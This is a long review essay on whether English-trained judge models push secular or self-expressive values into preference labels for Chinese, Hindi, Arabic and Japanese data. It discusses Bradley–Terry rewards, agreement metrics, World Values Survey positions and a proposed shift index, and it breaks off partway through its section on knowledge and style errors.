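# Do English-trained judge models impose their norms when labelling preferences in other languages?

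## How model judges label preferences in other languages

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word across a vast collection of writing. Prediction alone makes a poor assistant, so developers add later stages of training. In one of them, the model learns which of two possible answers people like better. This stage uses preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two answers. Whoever compares the answers adds a preference label, which records which one they judged better.

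People used to do most of the work of comparing answers, but developers now give much of it to other models, called judges, which are faster and cheaper. A judge's label is a synthetic label, and a native label comes from a native speaker who knows the culture. Many judges are English-trained, meaning that they learned mostly from English text or from preference labels collected in English, even if they handle dozens of languages. When such a judge compares two answers in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese, it may simply pick the better one, but it may also apply the values and manners of English-speaking countries. A model trained on its labels could then pass these on to users who do not share them. Researchers disagree about how much this happens. Some argue that judges impose values, others that judges lack local knowledge or follow habits of style, and others find that judges mostly agree with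 native speakers.

### From two answers to a training signal

A label holds very little information: A won, or B did. Developers turn many such labels into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives every answer a score r, its reward, and ties the scores to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

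Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. A reward model learns to produce these rewards. Training makes the recorded labels as likely as possible under the model by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to the reward for every Hindi answer would change nothing. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) built a multilingual method on this fact in *CROCO*. They argue that a reward model trained only on English preferences can still label Danish or Italian pairs if it ranks answers consistently within each language, even if its scores aren't comparable between languages.

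*Large Language Models* (2026) describes the older form of preference optimisation, in which a reward model learns from the labels to score the language model's answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry expression to the language model itself, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with a frozen earlier copy of the model as the baseline.

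Neither method records why an answer won. The label is the same whether the judge picked the answer for its grammar, its length or its view of marriage.

### Where the labels come from

The cheapest way to get preference labels in a new language is to translate an English set and keep the original labels. *Relic* (2025) did this with three well-known English preference sets to test reward models in Indian languages, using machine translation followed by a manual check. Others train on such data, including translations of UltraFeedback, a large English set with synthetic labels. This training can have little effect. *RightNow-Arabic-0.5B-Turbo* (2026) describes DPO on 6,750 pairs from an Arabic version of an English mix, and the training loss ended near 0.693. The Bradley–Terry expression gives this value, the natural logarithm of 2, when both answers score equally, so the small model had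 learned almost nothing from those pairs.

Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, object to translating preference data because translation introduces errors and "translationese", the stiff prose of translated text. A further problem is that even a flawless translation keeps the preference of whoever labelled the English pair. If American raters preferred the answer that told a daughter to move out, the Hindi version would still mark that answer as the better one.

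A second method is to have a judge label answers that models wrote directly in the target language. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open Swiss model, describes this process. The developers took a set of prompts that includes multilingual chat, discarded the existing answers and labels, and had 24 models of very different sizes write new answers. Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then rated each answer from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each quality, the developers averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, instead of using the single digit it would have printed. They then averaged the results over the four qualities. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, which yielded 245,898 pairs. In a later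 stage, a smaller Qwen model scored new answers for helpfulness during training, so native speakers had no fixed set of labels to check beforehand.

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer at a time. Both prompted language models and reward models can do this. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tests both kinds. It gives the prompted models a written one-to-five scale, while the reward models receive only the prompt and the answer and return a number. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers together. Jin and colleagues chose this form for their Chinese set because pointwise scores were often identical for answers that differed only slightly. Because a pairwise judge may favour whichever answer comes first (or second), they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the scores.

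The third approach is to hire native speakers. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) had Chinese, Arab and Japanese annotators rate, from 1 to 10, how well nine models' answers to culture-specific questions met local expectations, and then paired the highest- and lowest-rated answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a human-labelled set in which 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, including Hindi. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, enough to estimate how opinion divides.

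Native speakers' labels do not always concern norms, though. The Indonesian annotators of *IndoPref* (2025) rated relevance and fluency, then picked the answer they liked best overall. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) instead had native Arabic speakers mark an answer down to the extent that it violated widely recognised community norms, and justify each rating in writing. Three people rated each of 9,738 answers, and the work took about 2,000 hours. The labour involved explains the appeal of model judges. It also explains mixed approaches such as *Pragyaan* (2025), which offers a preference set of 100,000 items in ten Indian languages and has human annotators refine model-generated text.

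### Which models do the judging

Teams that build a model for one language or region have mostly used a judge built by others. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, collected no human labels because they lacked the resources. *Jais 2* (2026), which covers an Arabic-centred model, identifies its judge only as "a frontier LLM". *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) used prompts that were 70% translations from English and had a judge label new answers to them. The resulting data went into training a reward model that was not released. The Japanese project described in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) used an open model from OpenAI as its judge. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) is the exception, as it trained its own judge, mainly on Indian-language preference data.

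| Work | Target | Judge | Form of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Chinese | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Pairwise, four qualities, both orders |
| Zhang and colleagues | Six European languages besides English | Skywork reward model on a Qwen base | One number per answer, 64 answers per prompt |
| *Apertus 1.5* | Many languages | Qwen3-235B, Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | Pointwise, 1 to 5 |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | Japanese | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Pointwise, 1 to 10 for helpfulness |
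| *Jais 2* | Arabic | Unnamed | Critique and a preferred answer |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | Hindi, Telugu, Tamil, Malayalam | Gemini Flash (Google) | Seven-point preference scale |
| Cheng and colleagues | Cantonese | Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | Pointwise, 1 to 5 on several qualities |
| *Outside the Purview of the Reward* | Indian languages | Own judge, 72.4% Indian-language training pairs | Pairwise |

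*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers that use judges to compare finished models, and most of them also used some version of GPT as the judge.

The table does not show which of these judges are English-trained. The Skywork model counts as English-trained because of its preference labels, although its Qwen base is multilingual. Outsiders can only estimate the mix of languages used to train the large commercial models. A judge that learns from Indian-language pairs is not independent of English-trained judges if one of them labelled those pairs.

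The Japanese helpfulness prompt lists usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. Jin and colleagues asked for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. Neither list mentions manners or values, so if a judge favours one country's norms, that bias will be part of its judgements of helpfulness or clarity, where a developer is unlikely to look for it.

### How researchers measure agreement

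Four measures recur in this literature.

- **Accuracy** is the share of pairs on which the judge's label matches a reference label.
- **Correlation** runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together.
- **Cohen's kappa** is agreement beyond chance: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's verdicts of one kind that are right) and recall (the share of true cases of that kind that the judge finds); macro-F1 averages it over all kinds of verdict.

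Accuracy and correlation can both mislead. Accuracy depends on who supplied the reference labels. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), which draws 50,013 pairs from 17 sources, some reference labels come from people and others from AI systems, so a judge could score well by agreeing with another AI system. Human disagreement also limits accuracy. When Jin and colleagues had three native speakers label 300 Chinese pairs, any two of them agreed on only 77% to 80%. Correlation ignores a constant offset, so a judge that scores every answer two points too high can still have a correlation of 1.

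Kappa can be zero even when annotators almost always agree, if nearly all their labels are the same. *PairPref* (2026) reports a check in which one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa is zero because two people accepting pairs at those rates would agree just as often by chance.

A bigger defect for the question of values is that none of the four measures shows the direction of a judge's errors. An accuracy of 75% means a quarter of the labels are wrong, but those errors could lean towards American opinion or be random.

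### Four reasons for disagreement

A judge may depart from native labels because it has a **poor command of the language**. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that the small model Phi-4-mini returned a valid verdict on only 1.9% of Yoruba items, and Llama-3.1-8B on 12.9%. Less severe problems are common. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), one small judge with English training examples correlated with the reference scores at 0.84 in English, 0.77 in Spanish and 0.59 in Basque. Training examples in several languages raised the Basque figure to 0.76. Wijaya and Winata (2025) also note in *mR3* that judges that work well in English do not carry over well to other languages. Poor command of the language explains less about large models judging widely spoken languages. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the strongest judge overall in *PRIMEAPE*, had its best macro-F1 in Hindi (65.5) and its worst in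 French (41.6), although the supply of training text would suggest a different order.

A judge model may be fluent in a language but lack cultural knowledge. Guo and colleagues found a claim in existing data that people in China commonly drink soup after the main dish. Native speakers considered it inaccurate or too general. A judge that had learned this claim would reward a false answer, even without a norm about how people should eat.

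**Habits of style** can also affect a judge's labels. Zheng and colleagues, who coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge" in 2023, described judges that favour an answer because of its position or length, or because they wrote it themselves. To limit the effect of length, the Japanese developers dropped every pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Cheng and colleagues instead required the chosen answer to be longer. On a benchmark that asks only for the letter of the right option, the share of bare-letter answers fell from 70% before this training to 10% after it, which they attributed to the length requirement. The developers set that requirement themselves, but a judge that favoured longer answers would have produced the same kind of pairs.

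The remaining reason is **different norms**. A norm is a standard of what is right, proper or polite, as distinct from a fact about a culture. For example, a judge model can learn the fact that many Indian parents expect a say in their children's marriages, but whether a good answer should advise a son to respect their wishes depends on norms.

Only this last reason can amount to imposition, which means that, on pairs that differ in norms, a judge's labels depart from native labels towards the norms of English-speaking countries, whether or not anyone intends it. Steering a judge, which means telling it whose values to apply, can look similar. *Apertus 1.5* does this in its final stage, where a judge checks answers against a written charter and suggests improvements. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the previous version, prints that charter, which is explicitly rooted in Switzerland's constitutional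 values. A judge that follows it is openly applying particular norms, but this is not imposition because they are not the norms of English-speaking countries as such.

### Locating the norms of a country

Applying the definition requires independent evidence of the norms people hold in English-speaking countries and elsewhere. The usual source is the World Values Survey. Social scientists have run it in waves since 1981, asking representative samples largely the same questions, and it now covers more than 100 countries. Respondents say how important God is in their lives, which qualities children should learn at home, and whether making their parents proud has been one of their main goals.

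The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed a small set of these answers into a cultural map with two axes. One runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and are associated with low trust in strangers, to self-expression values, which favour personal autonomy, tolerance and political participation. Each country is a point on the map, and researchers can plot a language model the same way by asking it the same questions, though whether surveys are a sound standard for this is disputed.

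The map allows more specific predictions than the term "Western values" does. The United States scores high on self-expression, but it is more traditional than China and most rich countries. A judge with American norms should therefore shift Arabic labels towards both secular and self-expressive values, and Chinese labels towards self-expression and, if anything, tradition. If a judge shifted Chinese labels towards secular values, it would be applying some other standard.

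A model's survey answers show what opinions it gives when asked, but not which of two responses it picks as a preference judge when the instructions mention only helpfulness.

### An index of imposition

The labels themselves allow a more direct test, and an invented example shows how. Suppose a researcher writes a set of Hindi pairs about family decisions. Answer A always advises deferring to one's parents, and answer B advises following one's own wish. Indian raters choose A 60% of the time. American raters, who see the pairs in English, choose it 25% of the time, and the judge 30%. The shift index divides the distance between the judge and the local raters by the distance between the two populations:

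(local − judge) / (local − English-speaking) = (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.60 − 0.25) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86

A value of 0 means the judge matches the Indian raters, and a value of 1 means it matches the Americans. This judge's value is 0.86. Training on its labels instead of the Indian raters' would also reverse which choice the reward model favours. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fitted to the Indian shares would score deference about 0.4 points higher than following one's own wish, while one fitted to the judge's shares would score deference about 0.85 points lower.

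However, a score of 0.86 does not by itself prove imposition. A judge that understood no Hindi and chose at random would pick A half the time and score 0.29. A judge that favoured long answers could score much higher. If B were the longer answer in 80% of the pairs and the judge always chose the longer one, it would pick A 20% of the time and score 1.14, higher than the Americans themselves, even though norms played no part in its choices.

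The test therefore needs control pairs that differ only in quality. For example, both answers might advise deference, but one contains a mistake or misses the question. If the judge picks the better answer about as often as Indian raters do, poor command of Hindi cannot explain the 30%. The index is meaningless if the judge picks the better answer barely more than half the time. Some of the mistakes should concern local custom, so that the controls also detect missing knowledge. In the main pairs, A and B should be equally long, to rule out an effect of length, and equally well written.

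The index fails when the two populations agree or nearly agree. If Americans chose A 58% of the time, the denominator would shrink to 0.02, and the coin-tossing judge would score 5. If they chose it 60% of the time, the denominator would be zero and the index would be undefined. Sampling error causes problems even at somewhat wider gaps, because with 200 independent judgements from each population, chance alone shifts the measured gap by about five percentage points. A researcher therefore has to establish a wide gap with one set of raters before testing any judge on it.

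Because the index compares overall shares, it can also hide disagreement on individual pairs. A judge could choose A in 60% of the pairs, as the Indian raters did, and score a perfect 0 even if it chose A in different pairs than they did. Accuracy or kappa on the individual pairs would show this disagreement.

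## The case that judges favour secular and liberal values

The argument that judges impose values rests on two claims. The first is that language models answer survey questions much as people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries do. The second is that judges, which are language models or are built from them, prefer answers that express those same values. If both are right, a developer who uses a model to label Arabic preference pairs gets labels close to those that people in Helsinki or Sydney would choose for an Arab user.

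Researchers have studied the survey answers since 2023 but have studied the judges' choices much less. The two sets of results also don't agree closely enough to support the argument.

### How models answer the survey themselves

*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten survey indicators that determine a country's place on the cultural map. Five are used for the axis from traditional to secular-rational values: the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority, whether abortion is justifiable, and an autonomy index based on whether people value independence and determination in children over obedience and faith. The other five are used for the axis from survival to self-expression values: happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and whether people prioritise order and stable prices or free speech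 and a say in government as national goals.

The standard study is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023). The final version (2024) expanded it to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The researchers asked each model the ten questions in English and told it to answer as "an average human being", a "typical person", a "world citizen" and so on. They averaged each model's answers over ten such wordings (GPT-3 got only one) and plotted the results alongside those for 107 countries and territories from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

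GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 units from Jordan. The nearest country to GPT-3.5-turbo was Sweden, and the nearest to GPT-4 was Australia. African and Muslim-majority countries were the furthest away for every model. The paper names the three closest countries for each of the four later models, and the United States is never among them, so "American" bias here can't mean that these models are closest to the United States.

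Tao and colleagues then added a country to the instruction, for example asking the model to answer as someone born and living in Jordan. GPT-4o's average distance from the named country fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. This is the best single piece of evidence for the values view, because GPT-4o could imitate Jordanian opinion well when asked, so ignorance of Jordan cannot explain why its default answers were so far away. A judge labelling an Arabic pair is usually not asked to answer as someone from a particular country.

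Naming a country brought GPT-4o closer to 71% of the countries and moved it further from the rest. The distance for Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so naming the country replaced an accurate default with something more like a caricature. For Taiwan, where the default was already about as far off as the average, the distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

### Does the finding hold for newer models?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models, including Chinese ones and an Arabic-oriented one, again in English. They could place ten of the twelve on the map, and all ten fell on the self-expression side. The average position was close to the one Tao and colleagues reported.

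On the other axis, which runs from traditional to secular values, the models shared no common position. GPT-4o-mini scored −1.72, well on the traditional side, and the Chinese model Qwen2.5-3B scored 3.96, above the top of the published chart. Tao and colleagues had found the same on a smaller scale: GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o gave secular answers, GPT-4-turbo gave more traditional ones, and the other two models sat near the world average.

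Individual models' positions are also unstable. When Nguyen and Ahmad rewrote the instructions in a friendly tone and in a combative one, without changing the questions, Mistral-7B moved by 2.4 units, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan. For 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that they could score, the noise from rewording and random sampling was larger than the spread between models. It is therefore safe to say that models lean towards self-expression, but not that a particular model has Finnish values.

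Most of those twelve models are small or old. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four recent ones: Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In a slightly different task, the models estimated what share of a population would choose each option. The paper's map also uses smaller units, with the average country 0.40 from the centre. When the question mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 from the 40 countries in the sample. Naming the country reduced this distance to 0.15–0.24.

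The remaining errors were small but mostly leaned one way on each axis. Qwen (0.12 units), GPT (0.09) and Claude (0.04) made countries look more self-expressive than they are in the survey, while Gemini showed no such error. On the secular axis, Claude, Gemini and GPT made countries look slightly too traditional, by about 0.05 each, and Qwen made them look too secular.

Even so, researchers commonly describe the models' default as secular. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), for example, describes aligned models as converging on a "Western, secular-rationalist value profile". That paper draws on map studies and other evidence, including opinion polls in which language models resemble young, liberal, college-educated Americans. But the map studies support only the claim about self-expression. Whether a model comes out as secular depends on the model and on how the researcher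 words the question.

### What judges choose when nobody describes the user

Tao and colleagues warned against assuming that a model's survey answers predict its behaviour in ordinary use. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges more directly by giving them two answers that differed in values and recording which one they picked.

Ghate and colleagues took realistic questions from PRISM, a collection that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. In PRISM, people from many parts of the world talk with language models and give feedback on the answers. The collection records each person's age, religion, region and other attributes, along with which answers they preferred, but not whether they preferred an answer for its values, length or tone. Ghate and colleagues therefore used only the opening questions, such as "Do you consider family important?", and had new answers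 written to their specifications.

They built the set in four stages:

1. They took 24 items from the World Values Survey, including the ten behind the cultural map, and matched each to a PRISM question on the same subject.
2. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two answers leaning towards opposite poles of the survey item. The answers had to read like ordinary replies and could not mention the survey.
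3. GPT-4o's answers then went through rewriting in contrasting styles: long and short, hard and easy to read, confident and hesitant, warm and cold.
4. As a filter, they kept the conversations on which GPT-4.1 always picked the right answer once it knew the relevant preference. Human checkers also examined the material for the ten core items and found 98.6% of it valid.

Every stance appears in both long and short versions, so a judge that chose answers only for their length would pick each stance equally often. The design therefore controls for length bias, which can invalidate an index of imposition.

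The study tested six judges, four of them prompted language models (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and two of them Skywork reward models, one on a Llama base and one on a Qwen base. Most of the study concerns steering, where the judge reads a profile of the user, and even the best judge picks the right answer only about 75% of the time. The condition with no profile shows the default lean. The choices on nine of the ten core items were as follows.

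| Survey item | Axis | Answer the judges favoured | Agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | Traditional–secular | Low | Broad |
| National pride | Traditional–secular | Low | Broad |
| Respect for authority | Traditional–secular | Less | Broad |
| Abortion | Traditional–secular | No common choice | Judges differed |
| National goals | Survival–self-expression | Self-expression and quality of life over security | Broad |
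| Life satisfaction | Survival–self-expression | Low | Moderate |
| Political participation | Survival–self-expression | Low | Moderate |
| Homosexuality | Survival–self-expression | No common choice | Judges differed |
| Trust in other people | Survival–self-expression | No common choice | Judges differed |

Ghate and colleagues describe these results as a strong secular lean and a moderate lean towards self-expression. The table clearly shows the secular lean, but it shows the lean towards self-expression less clearly. Low life satisfaction and low political participation belong to the *survival* end of the axis, and the judges split on two other items. They clearly favoured self-expression only in their choice of national goals.

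This is nearly the reverse of the survey results. When models give their own answers, they agree on self-expression and vary on the secular axis, but when they act as judges, they agree on the secular items and are mixed on self-expression. Two models appear in both studies. Qwen2.5-7B scored −0.60 on the secular axis when Nguyen and Ahmad surveyed it, slightly to the traditional side of the average country, yet as a judge it was part of the broad agreement against God, national pride and authority. Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer the survey's questions on abortion and homosexuality in all 30 wordings, but a judge in a pairwise comparison has to pick a winner. A developer could therefore use it to label pairs on these topics without being able to learn its position by asking.

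It is therefore doubtful that a judge simply rewards whatever it would say itself. The claim that judges favour secular values needs direct evidence from their judgements.

### How much weight the lean can bear

*EVALUESTEER* reports 165,888 comparisons, but it counts each pair of answers once for each of 288 invented users. When the prompt includes no user, each survey item has only one question and one pair of opposed stances, written in sixteen combinations of style. The findings on God and national pride therefore each rest on a single question from PRISM. If GPT-4o wrote a clumsy patriotic answer, all six judges could reject it for its clumsiness. The human checks make this less likely, as does the similar result on three secular items, but several hundred different questions would be stronger evidence.

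The six judges are also not independent of one another, because the two reward models come from the same developer and one of them shares its Llama base with another judge.

The judges' apparent lean towards secular values may instead be a lean towards noncommittal answers, and the default condition can't separate the two. Ghate and colleagues note that the two answers in an item aren't always opposites; on abortion, one may just be more neutral. Suppose a user asks about religion, and one answer treats faith as central to a good life while the other says that people find meaning in different ways. Without information about the user, the second is a reasonable choice because it presumes less. The study would record that choice as low importance of God, although the judge might equally reject an answer that called religion a delusion.

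The distinction may not matter much to the developer of an Arabic assistant. If most users expect an answer about death or marriage to mention God, a judge that favours neutral answers will keep marking the expected answer as worse.

How unusual are the judges' preferences among people? Ghate and colleagues sorted about 94,000 respondents from the survey's seventh wave into four groups, according to whether they fell above or below zero on each standardised axis:

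| | Survival | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| **Traditional** | 41.0% | 12.8% |
| **Secular** | 17.2% | 29.0% |

The judges' choices put them in the secular and self-expressive group, which holds 29% of respondents. The largest group, at 41%, is traditional and survival-oriented. The split is closer on the secular and traditional dimension alone. By this measure, 46.2% of respondents are secular and 53.8% are traditional, so a judge that always favoured the secular answer would match the values of a large minority.

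The survey interviews a similar number of people in small and huge countries, so its shares are not shares of the world's population. It also counts people as "traditional" if they are more traditional than the average respondent. A person's beliefs don't determine which answer they would prefer from an assistant, and a devout user may still want a neutral reply to a question about religion in general. The survey shares show that a secular default will be foreign to a great many users, but they can't replace native labels. The study collected no such labels, so there is no local figure to put into the shift index.

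### Reward models and American opinion

"Liberal" has a domestic American meaning as well, and a study of American opinion points in a different direction. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models in 2024 on 493 questions from polls by the Pew Research Center. Each reward model scored every possible reply to a question, and Elle turned the scores into shares with the softmax formula:

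share of reply c = exp(r(c)) / (sum of exp(r) over all the replies)

The shares then served as the model's "opinion", which Elle compared with the replies of 60 demographic groups.

The reward models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low. This is not the pattern we would expect if reward models shared the opinions of liberal graduates.

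The seven models agreed fairly well on the order of the groups. Elle measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two models put the groups in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.67 over all groups. Within categories it ranged from 0.91 for income to 0.05 for US citizenship, with 0.83 for political party and 0.42 for education, which is half of the headline result. How closely a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. Scores against all PRISM participants combined ranged from 0.732 for the worst model to 0.930 for the best, where 1 is a perfect match.

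The measure could produce such a ranking even if the model and the groups shared no opinions. If the rewards for two replies to a question differ by only 0.2, softmax turns them into shares of 55% and 45%. A group in which 90% prefer the same reply as the model is then 35 points away from it, while a group in which 60% prefer the other reply is only 15 points away and counts as the better match. Reward models whose scores differ little will therefore resemble whichever groups are most divided among themselves, and poorer or less educated groups may be more divided on Pew's questions.

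In preference labelling, though, a reward model with that gap of 0.2 would mark the same reply as better every time, and a language model trained on those labels would learn a clear preference. Elle's results are good evidence that reward models have stable leanings, but weaker evidence about who shares them. They show that "judges are liberal" is too simple a summary, but they don't refute *EVALUESTEER*, which looked at choices between complete answers.

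### A case in which judges sided with Chinese raters

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) directly compares judges with people from two countries, although it uses pictures. Five American and five mainland Chinese annotators answered evaluative questions about 626 generated images of food, clothing and buildings on a scale from 1 to 5. A typical subject is convenience-store meals, which people in the United States associate with low quality and people in China associate with fresh and reliable cooking. Annotators agreed well within each group, but the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.12).

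Six recent judges, three made in America and three in China, then answered the same questions. Their average error was 1.37 points against the American raters and 1.03 against the Chinese raters. All six were closer to the Chinese raters, though the American-made judges slightly less so. Nearly all of the difference came from Chinese images, where the average error was 1.83 against the American raters and 0.94 against the Chinese raters. On American images, the judges were a little closer to the American raters.

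Lee and colleagues don't conclude that the judges' ratings reflect Chinese tastes. The judges hardly ever gave a 1 or a 2, even where the American raters did so consistently. The Chinese raters tended to give the disputed images higher marks, so a judge that avoids low marks will land closer to them. Part of the lean towards the Chinese ratings remained when the researchers told the judges to answer as Americans, so the avoidance of low marks may not fully explain it. But the researchers also warn that the direction of the lean depends on how they chose the images.

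A judge's tendency to avoid low marks matters less for preference labels than for scores, because a judge that scores every answer between 3 and 5 but keeps the order still picks the same winner. The study also doesn't cover religion or the family. It does rule out one strong form of the imposition view, in which American-made judges favour the American position whenever the two countries disagree.

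### Where the countries lie

*EVALUESTEER* measured the judges' secular lean using English questions and answers written by one model. The lean's effect on labels in other languages would depend on how far local values are from those the judges favour, and in which direction. The cultural map gives a rough guide.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that the United States has a fairly traditional position on the 2023 edition of the map because religion and nationalism are stronger there than in other industrial democracies. China and Japan belong to a Confucian group near the secular end. Both score well above the United States on the secular axis and below it on self-expression, and Japan scores higher than China on each. Nguyen and Ahmad computed a point at 1.5 on the secular axis and 0.5 on self-expression, and found its nearest neighbours in East Asia and Eastern Europe. Arab countries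 such as Jordan and Egypt lie towards the traditional, survival-oriented corner. India is far below the United States on self-expression but about as high on the traditional–secular axis, though editions of the map vary on the latter.

A judge that favours low importance of God and low national pride therefore makes choices that look more like those of Sweden or the Netherlands, or of the less religious part of the American public, than like those of the average American. Other English-speaking countries, including Australia and Britain, are more secular than the United States, so a secular lean could still count as imposition, but calling it Americanisation would be misleading. Whether the lean comes from English text, from the people who supplied the preference labels or from developers' policies is a separate question.

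The positions yield different predictions for different languages, depending on which norms the judge applies.

| Language of the pairs | Local values compared with American ones | Shift if the judge has average American values | Shift if the judge has a general secular lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese | More secular, less self-expressive | Towards tradition and self-expression | Little on religion, or further towards secular values |
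| Hindi | Similar on the secular axis, less self-expressive | Towards self-expression | Towards secular values |
| Arabic | More traditional, much less self-expressive | Towards secular values and self-expression | Towards secular values |

Researchers often start with Arabic because the largest errors should appear there. But Arabic is a poor test of whose norms a judge applies, because American values and a general secular lean both push Arabic labels the same way. Chinese and Japanese are better tests because the two influences affect their labels differently.

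An example with invented numbers illustrates the shift index. Suppose answer A gives faith a central place and answer B leaves it out. In this example, American raters choose A 45% of the time, Arab raters 85% and Chinese raters 20%, while a secular judge chooses it 10% of the time in every language.

Arabic: (0.85 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.45) = 0.75 / 0.40 ≈ 1.9

Chinese: (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.20 − 0.45) = 0.10 / (−0.25) = −0.4

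A judge with American values would score 1 in both languages. The secular judge scores above 1 in Arabic because it overshoots the Americans, and below 0 in Chinese because it has moved away from them. A researcher who tested only Arabic might well report a severe American bias. The judge's error is also much larger in Arabic, at 75 percentage points against 10 in Chinese, so the same judge could look harmless to a Chinese developer and badly wrong to an Arab one.

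Each axis averages attitudes on several topics, whereas a label applies to a single pair of answers. Chinese raters might give religion as little weight as the judge does and still prefer answers that express pride in the country. The judge's labels would then match theirs on religion but not on patriotism, and a single score for "secular values" would hide the disagreement. Countries also don't match languages exactly. Arabic pairs may come from Morocco or Iraq, and Hindi speakers are only part of India's population, so a country's position is at best a first guess at how native speakers would label pairs in their language.

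Using a judge model from the region does not guarantee local values either. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with survey respondents from the three countries. Of the nine pairings of model and country, the worst match was between the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, and Chinese respondents.

The closest thing to a test of these predictions looks at the advice models write, not yet at the labels they give. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to three leading models on behalf of users in ten countries, and scored the 840 replies against the World Values Survey on a scale from collectivist to individualist. That scale is not one of the map's axes, but it has much in common with self-expression. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than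 local opinion. The gap was 0.82 in India and 1.85 in Nigeria, and it widened in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, as the values view predicts for Hindi.

The pattern reversed for dilemmas about authority at work and for one country, Japan. Advice to users in Japan was 0.43 points more *collectivist* than Japanese survey answers, which the study attributes to old stereotypes of the country. Daryani and colleagues also found Japan among the five countries that current models place least accurately. A judge that applied the same picture of Japan to Japanese pairs would reward more deference to family and company than Japanese raters want, and liberal values would not explain its errors.

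## The case that missing knowledge and habits of style explain the gap

The rival to the values account is that gaps in knowledge, such as an outdated picture of Japan, and habits of style cause most disagreement between judge models and native speakers. The judge misses details that a local reader notices at once, or it rewards the same surface features, such as length and an assured tone, in every language.

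Missing knowledge and habits of style should produce different errors. A judge that lacks knowledge should do badly where the better answer depends on local detail, and worse for some communities than for others, but its errors should not lean in a common direction. A judge with a habit of style should make the same kind of error everywhere, including in English. Neither explanation accounts well for the secular lean in *EVALUESTEER*, where the questions were in English and every stance came in several styles. They are alternatives to the values explanation mainly for labels in other languages.

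### Errors that local readers notice

*JuICE* (2026) tests whether judges can find the mistakes that make a text seem inauthentic to people from the country it describes. Three models wrote 1,050 responses, consisting of stories, creative ideas and how-to advice, about life in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Each country has 150 responses in English, and the last three have another 150 each in Korean, Indonesian and Bengali respectively. Another model corrected the grammar so that clumsy sentences would not distract readers from subtler problems.

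The researchers recruited 44 native annotators, who had all spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. The annotators marked every passage that struck them as culturally or linguistically wrong and explained why. Two annotators read each response, and two judge models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same task separately. The second annotator then checked each error the first had found, and both annotators checked the errors the models had found. The final set contains the 7,470 errors that every human checker accepted.

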